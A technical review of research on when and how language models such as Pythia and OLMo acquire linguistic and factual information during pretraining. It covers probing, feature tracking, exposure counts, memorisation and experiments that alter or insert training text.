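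The subspace angle is the weakest of the three measures for this purpose. The angle between consecutive checkpoints rose until step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and fell to around 20° by the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly follows the learning-rate schedule. All five sizes use a schedule of the same shape, so their angles would correlate even if the models had little else in common. Pythia's early checkpoints are also fewer steps apart than its later ones, so angles from different periods are measured over different amounts of training.

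The schedule could also explain when the scores start to rise. Every size reaches its peak learning rate at step 1,430, close to the point where the probes begin to improve. If learning speeds up once the rate is high enough, all sizes would start improving together because of the schedule, not their size or the text. Training the 70M model with a warm-up three times as long would test this, and a run stopped at step 10,000 would take about 36 GPU-hours.

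Citations of this study will be clearer if they give step numbers rather than its phase names. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the "initial" learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the "critical" one. One of their headings places most improvement in the critical phase, but in the paragraph below it they write that most learning on all their metrics happens between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which matches the probe curves.

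The weights do change substantially in the later period. In the training maps, the second and third changes of state came between steps 18,000 and 73,000 on average at every size, although the text places them before step 10,000. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions also keep changing. At step 10,000, they agreed with the same model's final answers at a kappa of only about 0.5. The linguistic information these probes measure therefore settles well before the weights or the answers do.

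### The late decline of small models

Benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every PolyPythias size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. Some of these small models' probe scores also got worse. In the 14M model, for example, small changes in the probe's direction late in training sometimes coincided with lower macro-F1 or a worse codelength ratio.

Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the decline to saturation, an explanation they take from work by Godey and colleagues (2024), among others. It concerns the output embedding table, which turns the model's last activation vector into a score for every token. If H holds the last vectors for many contexts and W is the output table, the scores are

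Z = HWᵀ.

The rank of Z, the number of independent directions in which its rows can vary, is at most the model's width. With a width of one, every context would rank the tokens in one fixed order or its reverse. The 14M model has a width of 128 and must score about 50,000 tokens. If good predictions need more than 128 independent directions, improving some predictions makes others worse.

A fixed limit explains a plateau more easily than a decline. In the account van der Wal and colleagues cite, the limit leads to a decline through a change in the singular values of the weights, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches each direction. The singular values become increasingly uniform, and then their distribution abruptly degenerates. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to the two unstable 410M runs, where the variance of the singular values dropped sharply as accuracy fell. Eight other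 runs had the same width and didn't collapse, so width alone can't explain the two collapses.

PolyPythias doesn't isolate the effect of width in the small models either. Between 14M and 410M parameters, depth also rises, the learning rate falls and the amount of text per parameter shrinks, and each of these could affect late training. The width explanation could be tested without new models by fitting a separate probe to every layer at steps 10,000 and 143,000. The explanation is about the last step from activations to tokens, so if it is right, probes on the middle layers should degrade less than the model's answers. The published scores can't show this because each probe averages over all layers.

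A falling probe score isn't enough to diagnose saturation, since accuracy at predicting a word's dictionary form also falls in Pythia-6.9B, which is 32 times as wide as the 14M model. The decline still affects comparisons between model sizes, because the smallest models score below their earlier peaks at the last checkpoint. Reporting each model's best checkpoint as well as its last would show how much of the gap between sizes comes from this late decline.

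### Do different families learn in the same order?

Model families differ in many ways, including training text, tokenizer and architecture, so it is hard to explain why their results differ. Agreement is easier to interpret because it holds despite those differences. Most of the evidence that properties appear in a common order is behavioural, based on what models output rather than on probes of their internal representations.

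Michaelov and colleagues tested whether simple statistics could predict the probability that a model gives to a word. They fitted a regression at each of 1,418 checkpoints:

log p(word) ≈ β₁u + β₅g + βₛs + c.

Here u is the logarithm of the word's frequency, g is the log-probability of the word after the previous four words, estimated from corpus counts, s is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context, and c is a constant. In every model, the weight on frequency, β₁, rose sharply to a peak, where the three statistics explained between 86% and 98% of the variation. Then β₁ fell while β₅ rose, and finally both began to settle. The models included Pythia models from 14M to 12B, GPT-2 models trained on other text, and models with two architectures that don't use attention.

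The models went through the phases in the same order but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, although their learning rates are lower. In the GPT-2 runs, which had only two sizes, the larger model entered the phases later. Timing also differed between model families, whether measured in steps or tokens. Models trained on half a million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which processes two million per step, so they needed less than a quarter of the text.

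The Pythia result seems to conflict with the PolyPythias claim that all sizes follow the same trajectory. Both could be right, because the PolyPythias correlations would miss a modest lag and because a model's predictions may develop at a different speed from the information in its activations. Size also affected how far the change went, with smaller models' predictions staying closer to plain word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues suggest this may be due to limited capacity.

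For each model, Liu and colleagues ranked their 91 simple tasks by when accuracy first passed 80%. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across 45 pairs of models from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 (another project with public checkpoints), the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Models learned copying first, followed by simple changes to strings and finding facts in a passage. World knowledge and logic came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

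How much the models agree depends heavily on what counts as having learned a task. Liu and colleagues tried four other definitions on 36 pairs:

| A model has learned a task when its accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of its own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of its own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

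Liu and colleagues reasonably suggest that the last two definitions are misleading, because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. But the fixed thresholds have a bias in the other direction. Tasks that a model never learned share last place in its ranking, and some tasks, such as spelling a word backwards, stayed near zero throughout. Two models that fail the same hard tasks therefore get a higher correlation, even if they learned nothing in the same order. Repeating the analysis on only the tasks that both models eventually master would separate learning order from task difficulty.

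Size may also affect the order. With the 80% threshold, the order in OLMo 2 1B correlated more strongly with that in Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with that in OLMo 2 13B (0.72), although the OLMo models share a corpus and a tokenizer. This may again be because a small model can't master some of the tasks. But with the 50% threshold, the order in OLMo 2 1B correlated just as strongly with that in a larger model, OLMo 3 7B (0.93).

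Liu and colleagues also predicted that a model would learn a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", no earlier than its parts. This was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. Those three all involved naming the first letter of a word. Noise may account for some of these exceptions, since several tests are very short. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets at least eight of ten arithmetic questions right about one time in six, so a high score by chance at one checkpoint can make a task seem learned earlier than it was.

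Liu and colleagues also analyzed activations, though not by probing in the usual sense. For each task, they computed a function vector, an average of activations or attention-head outputs over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a held-out combined task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The mean squared correlation between predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. This measure ignores whether a predicted curve is too high or too low overall. For Pythia 410M it was 0.68, but the predictions were off by 19.5 percentage points on average. The comparison tasks also included close relatives of the held-out one, such as the same translation in lower case instead of capitals. When all combined tasks were excluded from the comparison, the average error grew by 13.5 points. The result links similar representations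 to similar learning curves, but it doesn't show when any information became readable. The study's checkpoints are also too far apart to show the order in which models learn basic grammar.

There is less evidence from inside the models, and some of it conflicts. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn the forms of words before their meanings. In Pythia, the preference for correct forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, while word vectors settled only after 100 billion. But the first result is based on output probabilities and the second on each vector's similarity to its final state, so the different measures may explain the gap. The PolyPythias tasks all use the same measure, and their scores for sentiment and named entities rose in the same period as those for part of speech.

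Their earlier estimate for when word forms appear, about 100 million tokens, should also be interpreted cautiously. Models are mainly learning word frequencies at that stage, and frequency alone can make one ending more probable than another.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how activations spread across directions, without using labels, and found three phases during the pretraining of both OLMo and Pythia. This is evidence that the two families go through similar internal stages, but not that they acquire particular properties in the same order. To test the order, researchers would need to run the same probes on the same sentences in both families, starting from early checkpoints.

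### Can information be readable before the model uses it?

A model chooses "are" over "is" when

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0,

where h is its last activation vector and each w is a token's row in the output table. A probe learns its own direction and isn't tied to these rows. Suppose h is (1, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0) after a singular one, and w_are − w_is is (0, 1). A probe can tell the two apart perfectly, but the model's preference is zero both times. The information is readable, and the model can't yet express it.

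*Learning to Read Out* gives Pythia prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compares how well a probe can read the subject's number from the last vector with which verb form the model prefers. In the simple set, every noun between the subject and the verb is singular, so the nearest noun doesn't reveal the subject's number. All prompts with the same subject noun go into either the probe's training set or its test set, so the probe can't succeed by memorizing nouns. The table includes only sets where the probe's accuracy started near chance (50%).

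| Model and test | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Answers, step 512 | Answers, step 2,000 | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, simple ("The keys to the cabinet") | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, more varied nouns and verbs | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| 1B, relative clause ("The author that admires the senators") | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| 6.9B, simple | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
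| 6.9B, more varied nouns and verbs | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

At step 512, the probe could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, while the models' answers were at or below chance. In the simple and more varied sets, the answers had improved by step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the length of the delay is unknown. In the relative-clause set, the answers never became as accurate as the probe, and the fully trained 1B model still chose the wrong verb form about a fifth of the time.

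The last row is a counterexample, because the probe and the answers improved together. Other tests in the same study are inconclusive because their untrained baselines are too high. In the untrained 6.9B model, probes already scored 92% on identifying who receives something and 86% to 89% on comparing numbers.

The output table is part of the reason for the gap. In Pythia, it reorganizes most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Replacing an early checkpoint's output table with a later one can improve its predictions. Across text in nine languages, the 1B model's vectors from step 256 predicted the next token better on average with the table from step 1,000. On English alone, that table made predictions worse, and the one from step 512 improved them only slightly. But the agreement answers at step 512 stayed at or below chance with every table tried from other intermediate checkpoints, so the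 activations also had to change.

By step 1,000, the 1B model's answers depended on a small part of its activations. *Learning to Read Out* reports that removing eight directions, which made up at most 1% of the last vector's length, lowered accuracy on the simple agreement test from 78.1% to 50.0%. This kind of intervention is much better evidence that a model uses information in its activations than a probe score is.

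The study also includes a controlled experiment in which three 31M models trained on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order and from the same starting weights. They differed only in the learning rate of the output table, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the usual rate. The early gap between a probe and the model's own predictions was smaller when the table learned faster. The gap closed by step 1,024 in the two faster runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest, although final losses were almost equal. Each setting had only one run. The output table also holds about 42% of the parameters in a 31M model, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

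This matters when comparing model sizes because Pythia's smaller models were trained with higher learning rates, so their output tables may develop sooner. That would make these models seem to learn earlier on any timeline based on their answers. Michaelov and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models they tested moved through the phases earlier, so this bias can't explain their result.

A fourth run halved the warm-up, and the features in the output table still peaked at the same step. This is only weak evidence that warm-up doesn't affect timing, because a fourfold change in the table's learning rate had moved the peak by just one checkpoint, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected.

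The step-512 result also appears to conflict with PolyPythias, where probe scores only begin to rise around step 1,000, but the tests are very different. The agreement probe makes a two-way choice on short prompts built from templates, while a PolyPythias probe for part of speech distinguishes 51 tags in natural text. The step at which a property appears depends on how hard the test is.

In OLMo 3, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a larger and longer gap, but for an artificial task. The model reads nine numbered sentences, and the researchers disturb its activations on every word of one sentence:

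h ← h + αrv.

The direction v has length one, r is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and α sets the strength. The prompt then asks which sentence was altered, and a linear probe predicts the answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. The main comparison disturbs the earliest layer of the 32B model with α = 4.

At step 1,000, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among nine options. By the end of training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But the probe already scored 37.2% at step 0, because attention passes traces of a large disturbance on to later tokens even in an untrained network. A weaker disturbance, with α = 1, lowered that baseline to 18.3%, and the probe still reached 76.9% by step 1,000, so early training did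 make the location easier to read.

The probe had an easier task than the model because it was trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model had to answer an unusual question without any examples. After so little training, the model may have failed because it couldn't understand the question. Asking it which sentence mentions a train, in the same format, would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty with the question itself.

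The size of the gap also depends on the setting. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed layer 6 of the finished model instead, the probe scored 83.1% and the model's answers scored 37.7%. They picked the main setting after looking at all the results, and it was the one where the finished model answered best, so it shows how well the model can eventually report the disturbance rather than how well it usually does.

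### When features form

Probes can only date properties that a researcher has thought to label. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a method that finds recurring patterns in activations without labels and follows them across checkpoints. It computes one set of feature strengths for each token from all checkpoints together and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from them:

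f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + bₜ

Here aₜ(x) is the activation for token x at checkpoint t, and âₜ(x) is its reconstruction. E and D are learned matrices, b and bₜ are offsets, and σ keeps most feature strengths at zero. Training penalizes active features in proportion to the length of their columns in Dₜ, so a feature that doesn't help at some checkpoint gets a column close to zero there. The length of the column therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

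Ge and colleagues applied this to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints. Some features existed at random initialization, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and then turned only slowly.

This agrees well with the PolyPythias probes on when information starts to appear and when its direction changes most. It also has the same main confound, since step 1,000 is close to the end of the warm-up. The agreement between 160M and 6.9B extends the PolyPythias finding to a much larger model, though with only one run at each size.

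More complex features tended to appear later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features in Pythia-160M, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time each feature peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for specific types of feature in the 6.9B model. Features that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence such as "A B" starts to repeat and help the model predict B after the second A, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

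That range is later than other work suggests. Van der Wal and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that induction heads, the attention heads that do this kind of copying, form in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens, or about steps 1,000 to 5,000, regardless of model size. The heads may form first and features for particular kinds of repetition later. The difference could also come from looking at a single layer or from the rule Ge and colleagues used to pick out induction features. Nobody has yet measured both the heads and the features in the same runs, so a date for "induction" in Pythia is only meaningful together with the method used to find it.

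To connect features with a model's behavior, Ge and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by the gradient of a task score with respect to that feature. This estimates how much the score depends on the feature, assuming the score changes linearly with the feature's strength. They report that feature development is causally connected to performance on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, but a linear estimate is weaker evidence than removing the feature and measuring the effect.

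*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed features in Pythia-1B across checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Some features first responded to specific tokens and later to a whole group, such as nouns formed from verbs. These changes continued after task accuracy had levelled off.

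## Linking probe results to the text a model has already seen

When a probe first succeeds at step 4,000, a researcher with the recorded data order can count the relevant examples in every batch up to that checkpoint. Reporting this count instead of the step number shows how much relevant text the model had seen. The count gives only a correlation, so some researchers have tested whether the exposures caused the change by rerunning part of training with altered text or with their own text inserted. Most of them measured the models' outputs, and few looked at activations.

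### Counting exposures

For an item i, such as a word or a construction, the exposure count at step t is

nᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) + cᵢ(1) + … + cᵢ(t − 1),

where cᵢ(k) is the number of examples in batch k. Relating this count to a probe takes five steps:

1. Rebuild the batches up to the checkpoint with the suite's own tools and settings.
2. Write a rule for what counts as an example. For a word, the rule must cover every token sequence that can spell it, with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. A construction such as "the keys to the cabinet are" needs a parser, and a hand-checked sample to estimate the parser's errors.
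3. Count the examples in each batch and add them up.
4. Run the probe on the checkpoint and keep a separate score for each item.
5. Plot the scores against log nᵢ(t) for all items and checkpoints together.

A plot of probe results against exposures needs many items. Suites shuffle their data, so the number of exposures to any one item rises almost in proportion to the step number, and plotting a single word against exposures instead of steps adds nothing. Suppose one word occurs 100 times per billion tokens, another occurs 10 times, and a probe needs 500 exposures to succeed. In Pythia, it would succeed at about step 2,400 for the common word and step 23,800 for the rare one. If success depended on general training progress instead, the probe would succeed for both words at the same step.

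Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used a procedure close to this one with OLMo 1B and 7B. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same training sequence. They covered 24 relations, such as a country's largest city, at eight checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors. Their code is public.

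To measure representations, they fitted a linear map for each relation instead of training a classifier:

o ≈ βWs + b.

Here s is the activation at the subject, o is the model's last activation before it answers, W is an estimate from eight examples of how o responds to small changes in s, and β is a scaling factor. The map is then used to edit s, for instance to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" when asked what Miles Davis plays. The share of edits that work, called causality, measures how well a linear map describes the relation inside the model.

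Causality correlated at 0.82 with the subject-object co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. In the 7B model, average causality was above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. In the 1B model, this took about 4,000 co-occurrences. These thresholds held at every checkpoint. A relation needs about 24 co-occurrences per billion tokens to reach 1,000 by the first checkpoint, but only 0.5 per billion to reach it by the last. Since the same threshold fits both cases, the total number of exposures seems to matter more than their rate or the stage of training.

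The linear map sometimes formed before the model could answer well. For foods and their countries, causality had reached 65% when accuracy was 42%. For stars and their constellations, the 7B model had 84% accuracy but 44% causality, and those pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The model may store such rare facts in a form that a linear map doesn't capture.

In an earlier term-frequency study, Biderman and colleagues measured only the answers of the deduplicated Pythia models. They asked the models arithmetic questions such as "What is 12 times 7?" and compared accuracy for each first number with how often that number occurred in the text seen so far. For trivia questions, they counted the training sequences that contained all the important names in a question and its answer. Accuracy became correlated with frequency only after step 65,000, and mainly in models with at least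 2.8B parameters.

This timing is hard to interpret. The smaller models rarely answered correctly, and accuracy that stays near zero can't correlate with frequency, so the frequency effect may have existed earlier without being visible in the answers. A probe could show whether it did, since activations can carry information that doesn't yet affect a model's answers. The 2.8B model's exposures may also need recounting because there is doubt about its training data.

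### Why the correlation isn't yet a cause

Neither study has a comparison run in which only the frequencies differ, so anything correlated with frequency could explain the results. Small numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply. Facts about large countries are common, but the countries' names are also more often single tokens and appear in a wider range of sentences. Merullo and colleagues' correlation uses only 24 relations, and repeated checkpoints of the same two models don't add independent evidence.

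Words that are frequent in the model's training data also tend to occur more often in the probe's training sentences, so the probe may learn them better even if the model represents rare words equally well. Giving every word the same number of probe-training sentences would remove this advantage, as would testing the probe only on words absent from its training set.

PolyPythias allows a better comparison without any new training, because the same word can be compared across ten seeds with different data orders. A word that occurs once per 100 million tokens should appear about 21 times by step 1,000, but by chance the count will range from roughly 12 to 30 across data orders, and more widely if a few documents contain most of its uses. Comparing each word only with itself controls for all its fixed properties, such as length or difficulty. Ten runs are too few to show much about any one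 word, so the analysis would have to combine hundreds of words. The seeds also change the starting weights, which adds noise but shouldn't favour the runs in which a given word appeared more often.

### Does position in training matter?

A shuffled corpus also assigns each passage a random position, which makes position easier to study than frequency. Biderman and colleagues asked whether Pythia remembers passages better if they came late in training. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and called the sequence memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then counted memorised sequences in successive groups of 512. If every sequence has the same small chance of being memorised, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution,

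P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!,

with one constant average λ. For the 12B model the fit was extremely good on both versions of the Pile, and Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

However, this test would miss a moderate trend, because it uses a plot that compares the overall distribution of counts with a Poisson distribution and ignores the order in which the counts occurred. Suppose the average rose steadily from 4 memorised sequences per group at the start of training to 6 at the end. The variance of the counts would be 5.33 instead of 5, which is hard to see on such a plot, even though memorisation had increased by half. Regressing the counts on their position would have been a more sensitive test. Exact reproduction is also a strict criterion, and many of the sequences that meet it may have copies throughout the corpus, so the position of any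 one copy would hardly matter.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, reached a different conclusion with a more sensitive measure and a comparison group. They used the log-probability of whole sequences and compared text from each stage of training with 2,000 validation sequences that the models never trained on. For text that the model saw at step g, the effect at checkpoint c is

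τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_(g−1)(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_(g−1)(∞)],

where Y(g) is the average log-probability of that text and Y(∞) that of the validation text. The first bracket is the improvement on the trained text since just before the model saw it. The second is the improvement on unseen text over the same period, which stands in for general progress. The method assumes that both kinds of text would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither.

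The immediate effect of training on a passage was strongest early on, when the learning rate was high. By step 95,000, near the end of the first pass through the deduplicated Pile, the most recent text had the largest effect, and much of the early text no longer had a detectable one. Effects were stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the 70M model showed no lasting effect. Lesci and colleagues suspect that their result differs from the Poisson result because the metrics and statistical methods differ.

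Banaei and colleagues found how a strong effect of a document's position in training can disappear by the final checkpoint. In their rerun of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps had a peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), of which 21% remained at the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.0217, but 82% of it remained. Multiplying these figures gives almost the same final effect for both groups, about 0.018. The falling learning rate weakened the effects of later documents, but those effects also had less time to fade. These two influences cancelled out under this schedule but may not under another, which is a good reason to analyze position at many checkpoints instead of only the last.

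All of these results concern output probabilities. To apply Lesci and colleagues' formula to probing, Y could be replaced with the log-probability that a probe assigns to the correct label. Each checkpoint's probe would train on a separate set of sentences, then score both the trained text and the validation text. For part of speech, the difference should be close to zero, since one sentence can hardly change how a model represents nouns. If it isn't, the activations retain information about particular sentences, and probing studies would need test sentences the model has never seen.

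### Replaying training with changed text

Biderman and colleagues also retrained models on altered text. They started from checkpoints of the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models at about step 133,000, 21 billion tokens before the end of training, and repeated the last 7% of the run on the same data with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 21%, from about step 113,000, with the same replacements. They compared the retrained models with the original ones, which had seen the same batches with the original pronouns.

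On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model links to an occupation, stereotyped choices fell at every size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on the CrowS-Pairs test, most clearly in the larger models, although the test's scores were noisy. The models' ability to predict ordinary text changed little. This comparison is much better evidence of a cause than a count of what the training text contains, because the two versions of the text differ only in their pronouns.

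The design has three limits. First, both replays began after the models had completed a full pass through the data, so every model had already learned from the original pronouns. The experiment therefore tests whether late text can override a bias, not how the bias forms. Second, a model that came to prefer "she" everywhere would also make fewer stereotyped choices about mostly male jobs, so results for mostly male and mostly female jobs should be reported separately. Third, the experiment has no rerun with unaltered text, so the measured effect includes rounding differences.

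Biderman and colleagues measured only behaviour here. In a probing version, a researcher would train a probe to predict an occupation's usual gender from the activation at the occupation word, before any pronoun appears. They would then apply the probe to checkpoints from the same training steps in two replays, one with altered text and one without. If the model's choices changed but the probe's score didn't, the new text would have changed how the model uses the association without removing it. Replaying the last 7% of the 1.4B run would take about 500 GPU-hours for each version of the text, and the researcher would first have to ask EleutherAI for the optimizer state at the restart point.

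Two studies did change training text and examine what happened inside the model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training samples that lead Pythia models to form interpretable attention heads, including the induction heads that continue repeated sequences. They used influence functions, which estimate how the weights θ would change if a sample x had been left out:

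θ₋ₓ ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(θ, x).

N is the number of samples, ∇L(θ, x) is the gradient of the loss on x, and H describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Lesci and colleagues point out that the usual derivation assumes a convex loss and a fully converged model, and neither assumption holds for language models. The estimates therefore need experimental checks. Chen and colleagues removed or added a small share of the most influential samples, which changed when the induction heads emerged. Doing the same with random samples had no effect. Repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML was especially influential. The models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt changed along with the heads.

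In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-1B models from scratch on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content, with two seeds for each mixture. They then trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy across heads was about 0.9 points higher with 25% forum text than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads had very high accuracy.

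This is direct evidence that changing the training text can change a probe's score, but it doesn't show that toxic examples in particular were responsible. The model with the most forum text trained on 25.7 billion tokens and the one with none on 20.1 billion, and there was no control with the same amount of extra harmless text. The confidence interval also seems to treat the heads as independent, although heads in the same model share a training run. Comparing several runs of each mixture would give a more realistic interval.

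### Inserting new text

Inserting text into the training data lets researchers control how often and when a model sees it, and choosing the inserted items at random makes them comparable on average to the omitted ones. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts to the training data of resumed OLMo runs. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a new suite of paired models, one in each pair with inserted text and one without. The table compares these studies with the OLMo 2 experiments by Bordt and Pawelczyk and by Banaei and colleagues.

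| Study | Models | Inserted text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | OLMo 1B and 7B, resumed after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens | Passages about fictional entities, shown once or ten times | The same model just before it sees the passage |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | OLMo 2 1B, retrained on 210 billion tokens | Ten experiments with 3.7 billion tokens in total | AI2's run, with the same starting weights and otherwise the same batches |
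| Wei and colleagues | Hubble 1B and 8B, on 100 or 500 billion tokens | Book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, with up to 256 copies each | A model without insertions, and items assigned zero copies |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, mid-training only | One document from each of 7,814 pairs, usually once but up to 32 times | AI2's run with the same seed, and the other document in each pair |

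All four studies measured models' probabilities or answers. Chang and colleagues, like Bordt and Pawelczyk, call some of their tests "probes", but they mean questions or sentences whose probability they track, not classifiers trained on activations.

A single exposure to a document has a small but measurable effect. Banaei and colleagues calculated each document's gain, τ(d), as its log-probability per token under their model minus that under AI2's, then subtracted the omitted partner's gain from the inserted document's. Across 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, the average difference was 0.0221 nats, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. For arXiv papers, the effect grew in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 nats after one to 0.726 after 32.

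The effect of each exposure fades, though. Chang and colleagues recorded probabilities at every step and found that they jumped after each insertion, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. Ten identical copies produced larger jumps than ten paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the two had similar effects. Each exposure had more effect in the 7B model than in the 1B model, but no more late in pretraining than early on. Chang and colleagues infer that a model may never learn a fact whose appearances are too far apart, because it loses each gain before the next appearance.

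Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less of the inserted text than models trained on 100 billion, which saw the same number of copies closer together. In six further 1B runs, Wei and colleagues inserted text during only one part of training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the final model had memorised more of it than when the same text was spread over the whole run.

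These findings seem to conflict with Merullo and colleagues' thresholds, which depended on total exposures regardless of how quickly a relation reached them. Both could be right, because a fact that a corpus states thousands of times in many different ways may become more stable than one inserted only a handful of times. A linear relation may also last longer than the exact wording of a passage. A researcher could test this by checking whether the probe's score is better predicted by the plain count nᵢ(t) or by a count that gives less weight to older exposures. Shuffled data spreads exposures evenly, which makes the two counts hard to tell apart, so the test needs insertions at chosen intervals.

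Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted the number of exposures during training. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to correct answers about four fictional texts, then increased or reduced the number of paraphrases in the next batches to keep that probability on a planned path. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. This method is good for making sure that a model learns something, but it doesn't reliably show how many exposures the model needs, because the program added more text when the model was doing badly. Assigning fixed numbers of copies at random, as in Hubble, gives a clearer relationship between exposure and learning.

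### A probing version of an insertion study

Hubble's checkpoints and inserted texts are public, so a probing study could use them without training new models. The inserted texts include biographies of invented people, with attributes such as nationality, birthplace and university. A researcher could train a probe for nationality on real people whose nationalities the model can state correctly, using the activation at the last token of each name, and then apply it to the invented people. Wei and colleagues chose names to suit nationalities, so the probe could do well from the name alone. Its accuracy on people whose biographies were inserted zero times would measure this effect, and any improvement for people with 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies would come from the inserted text.

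Testing grammatical and semantic properties requires new training runs because Hubble wasn't designed for them. One option is to add sentences with made-up nouns to the training data, using half the nouns as animals and half as tools, and randomly assigning each noun to appear in 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. The probe would learn the distinction from real words, and its score on the made-up ones would show how many exposures the model needs to place a new word in the right category. With 50 nouns at each level, this takes 4,250 sentences, a negligible share of the data. The probe's probability for the correct category would be a better measure than accuracy, because with so few nouns per level, an accuracy difference of less than about 20 points could be chance.

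The design should include an unaltered rerun, and the researcher should choose the probe, the layer and the outcome measure before looking at any results. If the model's weights drift slightly between the runs, the drift will show up in the results for nouns with no inserted sentences. Using two or more data orders would also help, because researchers can't tell from a single run how much the learning curve depends on which other texts surrounded the insertions.

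### Exposures that a count misses

Finding zero matches in the training data rarely means that a model has seen nothing relevant. Banaei and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for stretches of at least 40 words shared with their documents, but such a search can't find paraphrases or shorter overlaps. In one of their comparisons, training on a paper's LaTeX source raised the probability of the text extracted from its PDF about a third as much as it raised the probability of the source itself. In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74% of the sequences word for word, although it had never seen those exact sequences. Ordinary text will contain far more near matches for a common construction than a researcher inserts, which is why made-up words are useful.

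Training on related documents can also make a text more probable. ArXiv papers that were in neither run were more probable under Banaei and colleagues' model than under AI2's, by 0.0421 nats per token, most likely because arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens. This gain is almost twice the effect of inserting a particular arXiv paper once. Comparing trained papers with general web text would have included it in the measured effect of exposure to each paper. A probe for scientific vocabulary could be misleading in the same way, so its comparison items should come from the same kind of text as its test items.

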